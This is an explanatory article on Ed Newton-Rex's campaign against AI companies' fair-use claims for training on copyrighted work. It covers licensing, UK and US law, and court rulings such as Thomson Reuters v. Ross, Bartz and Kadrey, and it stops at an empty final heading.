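# Ed Newton-Rex's criticism of OpenAI's and Google's fair-use lobbying

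## Who Ed Newton-Rex is and what he was answering

Ed Newton-Rex is a British composer and former AI executive who campaigns against training generative AI on creative work without permission. Since late 2023 he has argued against the view, shared by most of the large AI companies, that they may train on copyrighted material without asking or paying its owners. OpenAI put a version of that view to the UK's House of Lords in December 2023, and OpenAI and Google put another to the US government in March 2025.

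### From Jukedeck to Stability AI

In 2010, Newton-Rex began building a program that composed music, and he turned it into Jukedeck, a London startup. Visitors to its website chose a genre, instruments and a duration, and about 20 seconds later had royalty-free music for their video. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, bought Jukedeck in 2019. He then ran ByteDance's AI music lab and later led product for TikTok in Europe, according to his King's College London staff biography, *Ed Newton-Rex*. He kept composing, notably for choirs, including the King's Singers and the Choir of King's College, Cambridge.

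In 2022 he joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, where he led the audio team. The team's main product, Stable Audio, which generates music and sound, launched in September 2023. Complete Music Update (2023) reported that Stability had trained it on licensed music. The company also shared revenue with the rights holders. So Newton-Rex has done what he tells AI companies to do, which is to get permission before training on people's work, and he did it at a company that investors had valued at $1 billion. He didn't claim that the arrangement would work for everyone. "I don't think there's a silver bullet," he told the BBC in *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*. A music generator also needs far less material than a chatbot, so Stable Audio is fairly weak evidence that the same approach would work for language models.

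In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that advises Congress on copyright, invited comments on generative AI. Stability argued on the first page of its 23-page submission that fair use protects AI development. Newton-Rex resigned over the submission on 15 November.

In his public letter, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, he gave a legal reason and a separate moral one. The legal reason was that generative models can produce work that competes with the works they learned from, which bears on one of the tests for fair use. He also argued that creators rely on copyright because society has set up the economics of the arts that way, and that companies worth billions were using creators' work without permission to build things that might replace them. This moral objection doesn't depend on how courts read the statute. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, replied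 on X that the company believed fair use "supports creative development", the BBC reported.

When Newton-Rex resigned from Stability, he called himself a supporter of generative AI, thanked his colleagues, and said the company took a more nuanced view than some of its competitors. He hadn't always kept to the standard he now defends. In 2022 he set text generated by a language model to music. When an interviewer asked in early 2024 whether he would do that again, he said he probably wouldn't.

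### What Fairly Trained certifies

That interview, Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, also covers what he did next. He had left Stability without a plan, but journalists kept asking him which companies trained their models the way he preferred, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. Even within one company, the audio team might buy licences while the text team scraped the web.

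On 17 January 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers used no unlicensed material. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data has to fall into one of four categories:

- material that someone with the necessary rights has supplied, under contract, for use as training data
- openly licensed material, where the licence suits the use
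- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

The same rule covers any outside model the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic training data. This closes a loophole. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that a single image generator may combine three models, each with different training data. Developers must also check that their suppliers hold the rights they claim, and must keep records of what went into each training run. Fairly Trained reviews certifications every year and charges between $500 and $6,000 annually, depending on revenue, plus a submission fee.

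A developer who relies on fair use can't get the certificate, even if a court were to rule in that developer's favour, because Fairly Trained treats such reliance as a sign that rights holders haven't agreed. The certificate requires consent but not payment. Fairly Trained reasons that rights holders who can refuse can bargain for money, credit or whatever else they want.

Fairly Trained's process has two weaknesses. It accepts consent from a record label or a stock image library, whether or not the individual musician or photographer would have agreed. It also relies on developers' written answers to questions, and nobody from Fairly Trained inspects their systems. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that much of the process was "trust-based". He thought this was adequate for the time being, because companies that train without permission are generally open about it.

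Nine companies held the certificate at launch, all working in images, music or singing voices. Early supporters included Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, whose president joined the advisory committee. Fairly Trained is therefore a useful source on which companies license their data, but it isn't neutral in the dispute.

### Why training raises a copyright question

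A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Modern networks have billions of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on AI training, illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which has the general structure ax + b and two adjustable numbers, 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 changes the function's outputs.

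The weights start out random, so at first the output is meaningless. The developer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the expected one, adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the expected output is the next word (or piece of a word). Scientific American reported that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, on some 300 billion words. Developers want the finished weights to capture patterns that carry over to new situations. Models sometimes memorise passages too, but suppose that a model never does, and that nothing it produces resembles anything in its training data.

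There is still a copyright question, because the copying happened earlier. To train on a novel, a developer first has to copy the text onto its own computers. Cleaning and sorting the collection tends to make more copies, and the training run makes still more. US law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce their work, whether or not the public ever sees the copy. Someone who photocopies a whole textbook, takes notes from it and then shreds the photocopy has still copied the book, even if the notes are original.

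The U.S. Copyright Office examines data collection, training and output as separate points at which infringement may occur. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't change the analysis, as the law firm Cline Williams points out in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its summary of the Office's report. A developer who has copied protected works needs permission or an exception.

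### Fair use in the US, and its absence in the UK

In the US the exception that AI companies rely on is fair use. Judges developed the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1976, in the part of the U.S. Code headed *Limitations on exclusive rights*. A court deciding whether a use is fair has to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
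2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, relative to the whole
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The law gives no formula for weighing these factors. The House committee that reported on the bill wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. It also wanted judges to be free to adapt the doctrine, especially during rapid technological change. Commercial use counts against a defendant but isn't conclusive.

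The general claim that training is fair use is a prediction about how courts will rule. A decision about one model, one set of works and one way of obtaining them may not settle the next case. Newton-Rex's legal argument relies on the fourth factor, while the companies strongly emphasize the first. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) described publishers and creators suing AI companies in courts across the country as of late October 2026. By then, the US Justice Department had filed a brief supporting fair use in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, as Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt.

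UK law has no fair use doctrine. It permits copying for listed purposes, and the closest to AI training is text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in works. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows this without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain can't rely on it. In 2024 the government proposed a broader exception that would have covered commercial training unless rights holders opted out, but abandoned it in March 2026.

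British legislators would have had to change the law before anyone could train a commercial model in the UK on unlicensed material, but American officials could help the companies just by defending the existing fair-use doctrine and leaving the courts to apply it.

### The submissions, in order

OpenAI's evidence to the Lords is dated 5 December 2023, but it is often cited as OpenAI (2024) because the press reported on it in January 2024, shortly after the New York Times sued the company. OpenAI had also been due to appear before the committee in person, but the chair told a hearing that nobody was available, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

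- **7 July 2023:** The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opens an inquiry into large language models.
- **30 August 2023:** The US Copyright Office asks for comments on AI and copyright. It receives more than 10,000, Stability's among them.
- **15 November 2023:** Newton-Rex resigns.
- **5 December 2023:** OpenAI sends its written evidence to the Lords.
- **17 January 2024:** Fairly Trained launches.
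- **2 February 2024:** The Lords committee publishes its report, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page.
- **6 February 2025:** The White House science office invites comments on a planned AI Action Plan.
- **13 March 2025:** OpenAI and Google publish their comments, two days before the deadline.
- **9 May 2025:** The Copyright Office releases its report on AI training in a pre-publication version.
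- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan.

The March 2025 comments were broad policy documents, and copyright was a small part of them. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed a 15-page letter that also dealt with export controls, state regulation and power lines. Google's 12-page response (2025) to the same request has one paragraph on copyright. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses to the request.

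### Need and permission

Both rounds rest on the argument that AI companies need copyrighted material. OpenAI told the Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without it, and in 2025 both companies tied access to it to America's lead in AI. Even if they are right, the question remains whether that need justifies using the material without permission.

Newton-Rex thinks AI companies' need for training data plainly doesn't entitle them to it for free. He told Scientific American that building these systems takes training data, specialised chips and skilled people. Companies spend millions on the chips and the people, and he couldn't see what justified trying to get the data for free. This seems right as a reply to the argument from need alone, since businesses have to buy many of the things they need.

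But the companies' side has a stronger version of the argument, which the U.S. Copyright Office describes as a warning that developers can't, in practice, obtain licences for the volume and variety of material that cutting-edge systems require. Developers can buy chips from a handful of suppliers, but the material on the public web has many millions of owners, most of whom have never offered a licence to anyone. If developers can't get permission at that scale, requiring it means weaker models, or none, and the benefits the public would lose have to count for something. The Copyright Office weighs such benefits under the fourth factor of fair use. If developers could get permission for enough material to build a competitive model, they would still need the material, but they would need to pay for it.

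## Can leading models be trained without unlicensed work?

In 2023 the Lords committee asked OpenAI for its position on using copyrighted works as training data, and what options there were for building models without them. OpenAI wrote almost nothing about whether developers could get permission. Its argument goes like this:

1. Copyright protects almost anything that people write, draw or photograph, from government documents and blogs down to forum comments and snippets of code.
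2. Leading models have to learn from trillions of words and images that reflect the full breadth of human experience. Books and drawings from over a century ago might make "an interesting experiment", but not a product that meets people's needs today.
3. So it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

The premises are nearly right. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, points out that copyright covers most crawled web pages. OpenAI's list goes too far on government documents, since works of the US federal government have no copyright in the US. The premises do support the conclusion that leading models need copyrighted material. To conclude that developers need to train on it without permission, you also have to show that they can't get permission for enough of it. OpenAI didn't argue for that, presumably because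 it didn't think it needed permission. It told the Lords that "legally copyright law does not forbid training" and that it complied with all applicable laws.

OpenAI accepted that there was "still work to be done" to support creators. It said websites could block its crawler, and artists could ask it to exclude their images from future training data for its image generator, DALL·E. It also mentioned a deal with the Associated Press and said it expected more. Such deals were meant to give it access to material that was "otherwise inaccessible", or to let it display content in ways that copyright doesn't allow. For training on material it could already scrape, OpenAI offered owners a way to opt out but not payment.

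Newton-Rex thinks opt-outs are unfair and don't work. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that when he ran one at an AI company, fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Others had missed the email or weren't sure what it meant. Some people never get the chance to opt out. Choirs buy his sheet music, then record and broadcast it without contacting him, and he has no way to keep those recordings out of a training set.

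### Copyrighted and unlicensed material

OpenAI's answer treats all copyrighted material as unlicensed, but copyrighted material is unlicensed only when someone uses it without the owner's permission. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), for example, is copyrighted by Parliament, but anyone may reproduce it under the Open Parliament Licence. A Wikipedia article is also copyrighted and openly licensed. An Associated Press story that OpenAI has paid to use is copyrighted too, but OpenAI has permission to use it.

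OpenAI knew that copyrighted work can be licensed, since it listed licensed material among its three main sources of training data. But the only alternative to copyrighted work it considered was the public domain. Its claim that today's leading models can't be trained without copyrighted material can therefore be literally true even if someone trains one without any unlicensed material.

Newton-Rex disputes the claim that models can't be trained without unlicensed work. In March 2024, when Fairly Trained certified its first language model, he told Wired that there was no fundamental reason why someone couldn't train a language model fairly, by which he means with permission. He does not dispute that models need copyrighted work, having trained one on copyrighted songs himself.

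### Language models trained with permission

Fairly Trained certified KL3M, a model that 273 Ventures, a Chicago legal technology company, built for clients such as law firms, which tend to worry about legal risk. Its early versions had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters. According to Wired, the training data was about 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of legal, financial and regulatory documents. Jillian Bommarito, a co-founder of the company, said KL3M performed better than expected, and credited careful vetting of the data. But KL3M is a small specialist model in a field where courts and regulators publish enormous amounts of text that anyone can use, while a general chatbot also needs to know about subjects such as cooking and football.

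The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, is a better test. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, had earlier assembled the Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. The researchers used the new collection to train two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes their performance as comparable to that of other developers' models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The model trained on two trillion tokens roughly matched Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023.

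The comparison holds model size and quantity of text roughly constant, so it comes close to isolating what a developer loses by using only open text. At that scale, the developer loses little. The Comma models tended to do well on tests of knowledge and coding, but worse on tests of everyday common sense. One plausible reason is that open collections have plenty of research papers and code but few personal blogs or casual conversations. If so, models do benefit from training on blogs and conversations, whose owners are the hardest to find.

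It's also unclear how far the approach scales. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run, which already had to repeat some of its sources many times. The small 2023 model that Comma matched was far less capable than the leading models of its time, and the gap has grown since.

The most ambitious attempt so far seems to be GPT-NL, a Dutch and English model that three Dutch public bodies, including the applied research organisation TNO, began work on at the end of 2023. *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (Digital Government, 2026), a Dutch government news page, describes the training data as exclusively material used with explicit permission. The project's slides (GPT-NL, 2026) list 26 billion parameters and about 1.8 trillion tokens of training data. Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from raw text,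 ran from June to December on 88 Nvidia H100 chips. A beta version followed in February 2026, according to KB, the Dutch national library.

GPT-NL also shows how much work it takes to train only on text whose use is permitted. Many Creative Commons licences attach conditions, and the developers rejected any text whose licence bars commercial use or adaptation. They also rejected "share-alike" text. They reason in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) that a model might count as an adaptation of its training data, and that they would then have to release it on the same terms. This cautious reading excludes text that the Common Pile accepts, such as Wikipedia. The GPT-NL team used only the clearly licensed parts of Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages that many developers rely on.

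The GPT-NL project licensed news from Dutch publishers. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* explains that a publisher may withdraw, but the developers can't retrain the model on demand, so they keep paying the publisher until they release a new version.

None of this produced a leading model, and the project didn't expect it to. In September 2025, GPT-NL (2025) set a target of at least the level of Llama 2 7B or GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The choice of data is only one possible reason for the gap, and computing power is another. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per parameter per token, which gives about 2.8 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-NL's pre-training and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. So the Dutch team had roughly the computing budget of a leading lab in 2020. As far as is publicly known, nobody has used a leading lab's current computing budget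 to train a language model only on material used with permission, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the data.

Synthetic text might stretch a limited supply of licensed text. *It's All Training* cites Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that learned mostly from machine-written textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Later Phi models again included selected web pages. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment in which a tiny model trained on annotated Wikipedia text matched one ten times its size at recalling facts. These results are encouraging for small models, but another language model usually writes the synthetic text. If that model learned from unlicensed books, the new model still depends on them indirectly.

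So Newton-Rex is right that there is no fundamental barrier to training a leading model without unlicensed work. This is a fairly weak claim, however, because practical obstacles, such as the price of the licences or the labour of arranging them, could still prevent it.

### What licences would cost

Newton-Rex addressed these practical worries in his December 2025 evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee. He said AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 "massive deals" before 2025, and he knew of many others that had never reached the press. HarperCollins was licensing books to AI companies for $5,000 each. At Stability AI, he had taken part in a deal for 800,000 songs from an audio company in return for a share of revenue. He thought it was normal for terms to differ this much, as the two parties in each deal find an arrangement that suits them both, and he called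 the mechanics of licensing "a solved problem".

Newton-Rex blamed "a huge lack of volition on the part of AI companies". In his account, they began training on unlicensed work when the stakes were low. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 7,087 self-published books from the website Smashwords, but never released it as a product. The datasets grew, the models became commercial, and other companies copied the approach. Investors then reinforced it, and he knew of cases where they had refused to back a company because it paid for its data and would have to compete with companies that didn't. If that's common, the lack of will is partly a collective problem, because a developer that might happily pay if everyone did can't afford to be the only one paying.

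Other evidence to the committee supports him. Reema Selhi of DACS, which manages copyright for visual artists, said it had contacted almost all the companies that make image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the outcome of the British government's consultation on copyright. Of 1,000 artists DACS surveyed, 84% said they would license their work for training if paid.

When the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee asked whether rights holders should be paid, Roxanne Carter, who leads on copyright policy at Google, said no for material freely available on the web. She was happy to pay for archives, specialised datasets and material whose owners had opted out, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). Her refusal was on principle, so lower prices or simpler contracts wouldn't change it.

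The number of deals is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the deals don't amount to permission for everything a leading model is trained on. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that a tracker run by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, had recorded 120 agreements worldwide by December 2025. Most seem to cover fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a small amount of high-quality material, or systems that look up documents while answering a question. Selhi added that many announcements are "content deals rather than copyright licences". In these deals, the AI company pays for delivery of good images and their descriptions but still maintains that it doesn't need a licence to train on them.

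Books3, the pirated collection in EleutherAI's original Pile, held almost 200,000 books. Licensing that many at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 each would cost about $1 billion, which is less than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a settlement over pirated books. The largest AI companies could afford this, but a university or a startup could not.

However, books are a small part of the training data. If a typical book has 100,000 words, $5,000 a book is five cents a word, and the whole collection has 20 billion words. Microsoft told the committee that high-performing models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles. Twenty billion articles of 500 words each would contain 10 trillion words. At five cents a word, they would cost $500 billion, which no company could pay.

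Nobody would pay a publisher's rate for a forum post. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, told the committee that any single item contributes "in effect, zero" to a model. He was arguing against licensing ordinary material at all, but if he is right, the fair price for most items is also close to zero, and the total could be reasonable. A revenue share like the one at Stability would also avoid having to set a price per word in advance.

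The harder problem is finding the people to pay. Copyright arises automatically, without registration. Microsoft said in evidence that nobody actively manages most copyrighted material, which makes it difficult to identify the owners and get licences from them. Carter similarly said that nothing on the internet carries a reliable copyright label and that no registry records who has licensed what to whom. Lord Knight, a committee member, objected that cryptocurrencies depend on reliable registries and work at scale. Carter conceded that a licence registry might be technically possible, but thought it would be very hard to keep up to date because licences change all the time.

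Newton-Rex's examples don't show whether leading models can be trained without unlicensed work. Labels and publishers can arrange licences for songs and books, but nobody acts for someone who commented on a 2009 blog post. If tracing that person costs more than the licence is worth, the deal won't happen, even if both sides would have agreed to it.

One partial solution is to deal with organisations that already represent many owners. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences on behalf of authors and publishers, was preparing a licence for AI training when Newton-Rex testified. Two of its member bodies represent about 130,000 authors and more than 4,500 publishers. techUK, a technology trade association, considers one-to-one deals unscalable but thought collective schemes might help smaller developers and smaller rights holders. However, the Agency's licence is voluntary, so it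 covers only rights holders who join.

Platforms can sometimes provide the rest. In 2024, Reddit announced deals with Google and OpenAI covering its users' posts, relying on the rights users grant when they sign up. One contract can therefore cover millions of authors, although probably few of them meant to agree to AI training.

Developers could also leave out whatever they can't license. The objection that some owners can't be traced matters only if their work makes models much better, and nobody yet knows how much it helps. The Comma results suggest that leaving it out does only modest harm to small models. No comparable experiment exists for the largest models, and the companies best placed to run one have little reason to.

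### The Lords committee and the government's response

The committee largely agreed with Newton-Rex. In its report of 6 March 2026, it called for a "licensing-first approach", in which commercial developers get permission to use British work and pay for it. It asked the government to rule out the opt-out exception proposed in 2024 and to require developers by law to disclose their training data. It also rejected the idea that training is a form of learning, and insisted that ordinary copyright rules should apply to large-scale copying for training.

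The committee reasoned partly that the companies' lobbying cast doubt on their confidence in their legal position, since they wouldn't need a new exception if they believed existing British ones covered commercial training. It concluded that they wanted to lower the risk of losing in court. This seems fair as far as British law goes, although a company could also want a new exception because it accepts that British law forbids the training and thinks the law is bad.

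Industry witnesses had argued that a new exception would lead to more licensing by making clear when developers need a licence and by bringing more training to Britain. The committee wasn't persuaded, because developers were already buying access to paywalled and archived material, and an exception would give them no reason to pay for anything else.

It accepted techUK's point that deals between individual companies don't scale, and recommended a variety of arrangements, including collective licensing. But it said Britain's best prospects lay in smaller, specialised models, whose developers need less material and care more about its quality. That is sensible advice for British policy, but it mostly doesn't address OpenAI's claim about leading models.

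In its own report on copyright and AI, published that month, the government dropped the opt-out exception and declined to back any of the other reforms on which it had consulted. *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that commercial training in the UK therefore still requires a licence. This requirement has limited reach because companies do most large-scale training outside the UK.

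The government's formal response to the Lords, on 15 May, made many of the same points. It said that developers must get licences unless an existing exception applies, but that it would not intervene in the licensing market for now and would set up a working group on support for smaller rights holders. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, but it did not rule out a broader exception. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, welcomed the change of direction, but argued in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) that voluntary best practice on transparency would not get developers to buy licences.

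On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the corresponding committee in the Commons, wrote to a minister to ask what the government was doing to support collective licensing. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which department was now responsible for the subject.

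## Is training on copyrighted work fair use?

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each told the US government that training does little or no harm to rights holders. OpenAI wrote that its models learn patterns from existing works and create something "wholly new and different without eroding the commercial value of those existing ...". In a public summary, OpenAI (2025) called this the "freedom to learn" and asked the government to secure it. Google wrote that fair use and text and data mining exceptions let developers train on publicly available material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and spare them long, unpredictable negotiations with the owners.

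Neither company offered figures to support this. OpenAI's two claims are independent of each other, since a new thriller can be wholly original and still take sales from an older one. Google would presumably have ended up paying in some of the negotiations it wants to avoid.

### Newton-Rex's argument from competition

Newton-Rex had already argued the opposite in his resignation column of November 2023. In outline:

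1. Whether copying is fair use depends partly on how it affects the market for the copied work, or the work's value.
2. Generative models can produce works that compete with the works they learned from.
3. So it's hard to see how training such models on copyrighted works can be fair use.

The first premise comes directly from the statute. The second is true for at least some kinds of work. Some people who used Jukedeck, Newton-Rex's old startup, would otherwise have licensed a track from a human composer. Around the time he resigned, he told Sifted, a startup news site, that generative models were "already to some degree replacing the demand for the original work".

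But a model that can produce competing work may not take many sales. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the tracks it received each day but only about 0.5% of streams. The effect on sales probably differs a lot between background music, news and literary novels, so a court would need evidence about the particular market.

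It's also unclear how much of the harm comes from the unlicensed copying. Stable Audio was trained on licensed music, and it also competes with composers. If a model trained with permission would have taken the same sales, the developer saved only the price of the licences by copying without it. Newton-Rex could reply that fewer such models would exist if developers had to pay, but that partly conflicts with his view that licensing is a solved problem.

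The weakest part of the argument is the step to the conclusion, because market effect is only one of the four fair-use factors. The Supreme Court called it the most important in 1985. But in 1994, in a case about 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Court gave more weight to whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. It also said that some market damage doesn't count. Copyright doesn't protect an owner when a parody or a harsh review destroys demand for the work. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised a trial judge for repeating the 1985 line without qualification. So Newton-Rex needs to show a kind of harm that courts recognise, and enough of it to outweigh any other factors that favour fair use.

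### Lost sales, dilution and lost licence fees

A court brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others distinguishes three ways that training can cost a rights holder money. The simplest is lost sales, since some readers won't pay for a newspaper if a chatbot will reproduce its articles on request. Everyone agrees that this harm counts against fair use, and OpenAI told the US government that it trains its models not to replicate works.

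Newton-Rex's argument is mostly about dilution, which is more contentious. Dilution occurs when people use a model to produce so many similar works that each existing one earns less, even though the output copies nobody's work. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* gives the example of a model trained on one of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels, among millions of other works, and later used to write romance novels. Quinn might lose readers even if none of the new books infringes her copyright.

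An owner loses the licence fee a developer would have paid for permission only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. Courts usually avoid this circularity by counting only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had already set up a system for selling photocopying licences.

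The US Copyright Office accepted all three kinds of harm in its May 2025 report on training. It admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the statute refers to the effect on the potential market without excluding effects from non-infringing works. It thought lost fees should count where owners sell licences or probably will, but saw no market to harm where nobody can overcome the obstacles to licensing. By that standard, this factor favours developers when they train on old forum comments whose authors nobody can trace, but favours the owners when they train on songs and news articles.

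The US Copyright Office gave no single answer in its report on whether training is fair use. It expected some uses, such as non-commercial research, to be fair. It thought that commercial use of vast quantities of work to make competing content went beyond fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. Courts are free to disagree with the Office. President Trump fired its head the day after the report came out.

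### What American courts have held

The first federal appeals court to decide a case on AI training ruled against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup building a rival search tool, hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, and the writers took many of the memos' questions from headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a 2025 ruling that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

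Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to build a tool that helps lawyers find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the court therefore considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", even though Ross's users never saw a headnote. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying. The court also found market harm, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

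The case also shows that fair use can't be decided by counting factors. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the trial judge gave two factors to each side, but Ross lost because the two that favoured Thomson Reuters mattered more. In 2023 the same judge had left market effect for a jury to decide, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the Third Circuit's finding that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training data "is rapidly developing". The headline overstates the ruling, because the licensing market counted under one fair-use factor, against a direct competitor with no good reason to copy.

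Ross's tool also generated no text of its own, so the ruling doesn't decide the generative AI cases. Kevin Madigan, writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), thinks its reasoning still threatens the defendants in those cases. A chatbot developer has a stronger argument than Ross had that copying was necessary. How much stronger depends on how good a model trained only on licensed and open text can be.

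Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models in the same week of June 2025, and both found for the developer on training. Bartz v. Anthropic concerned the books used to train the company's Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought millions of printed ones, which it scanned after cutting off the bindings. Judge William Alsup held that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

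Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, less than the $5,000 HarperCollins has charged for a licence. Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors whose books Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He too found the training highly transformative. But he wrote that the authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments, and that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

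| | Ross (Third Circuit) | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Yes, because Ross was building a replacement for Westlaw | The authors didn't claim that Claude's output copied their books | No, because Llama couldn't reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books |
| Dilution | Ross's tool wrote nothing | Doesn't count | Counts, but the authors had no real evidence of it |
| Lost licence fees | Yes, because a market was developing | Don't count | Don't count, because the argument is circular |

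On dilution, Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria answered that teaching children is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. He expected generated novels to have little effect on sales of Agatha Christie's books, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Chhabria is surely right that the scale is different, but that doesn't settle whether copyright law should protect authors from competition on that scale.

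The New York litigation against OpenAI may be a better test for rights holders. Publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and in early November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several of the outside briefs OpenAI cites attack the dilution theory.

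But the publishers can argue market harm without relying on dilution. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles verbatim, which would support a claim of lost sales. News publishers already sell licences to AI companies, and the Texaco ruling, which binds the New York court, helps them argue that lost licence fees count as market harm. The authors who sued in California had much weaker evidence on both points.

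### The best case for fair use

The best argument for the companies is that generated works may compete with older ones, but copyright doesn't exist to prevent this. That argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's claim that training leaves the value of existing works intact.

Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate that July, treats training and output as separate uses. He considers building a new technology a legitimate new purpose and says courts can deal separately with any output that copies a particular work. Training on huge datasets began in universities, and he argues that if courts accept it there, they can't say the same training at a company has no legitimate purpose. He also thinks the dilution theory is unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets Congress protect authors' own writings, which don't include someone else's new romance novel. He dismisses Chhabria's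 remarks on dilution as dicta, comments the judge didn't need to make to decide the case.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees about dilution. Its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, argues that copyright law doesn't recognise dilution as a harm. A 1992 ruling by the appeals court that covers California gives this view some support. Accolade, a games company, had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The court ruled that this copying was fair use, even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's.

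Most of these arguments have reasonable replies. Accolade had to copy the code to reach functional details that copyright doesn't protect, whereas a language model learns partly from how authors express themselves. Lee is right that Chhabria's remarks are dicta, but Alsup's contrary view doesn't bind other judges either. Courts judge fair use case by case, so a court could accept training in a university laboratory and still reject it for a commercial product.

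Defenders of the dilution argument can reply that nobody is proposing to ban the new romance novels. A human novelist who reads Bridgerton for inspiration hasn't copied it, but a developer has, and the statute requires courts to consider the effect of that copying. The EFF could answer that this would let Quinn charge for competition she has no right to stop. Both readings fit the wording of the statute, so a higher court will probably have to choose between them.

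*EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) also compares today's fears with those of the composer John Philip Sousa, who warned in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy music composition. Neither did, but the example also supports Newton-Rex's case, because in 1909 Congress required the makers of piano rolls and records to pay composers two cents a copy, and the recording industry still grew.

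### Newton-Rex's account to the Lords

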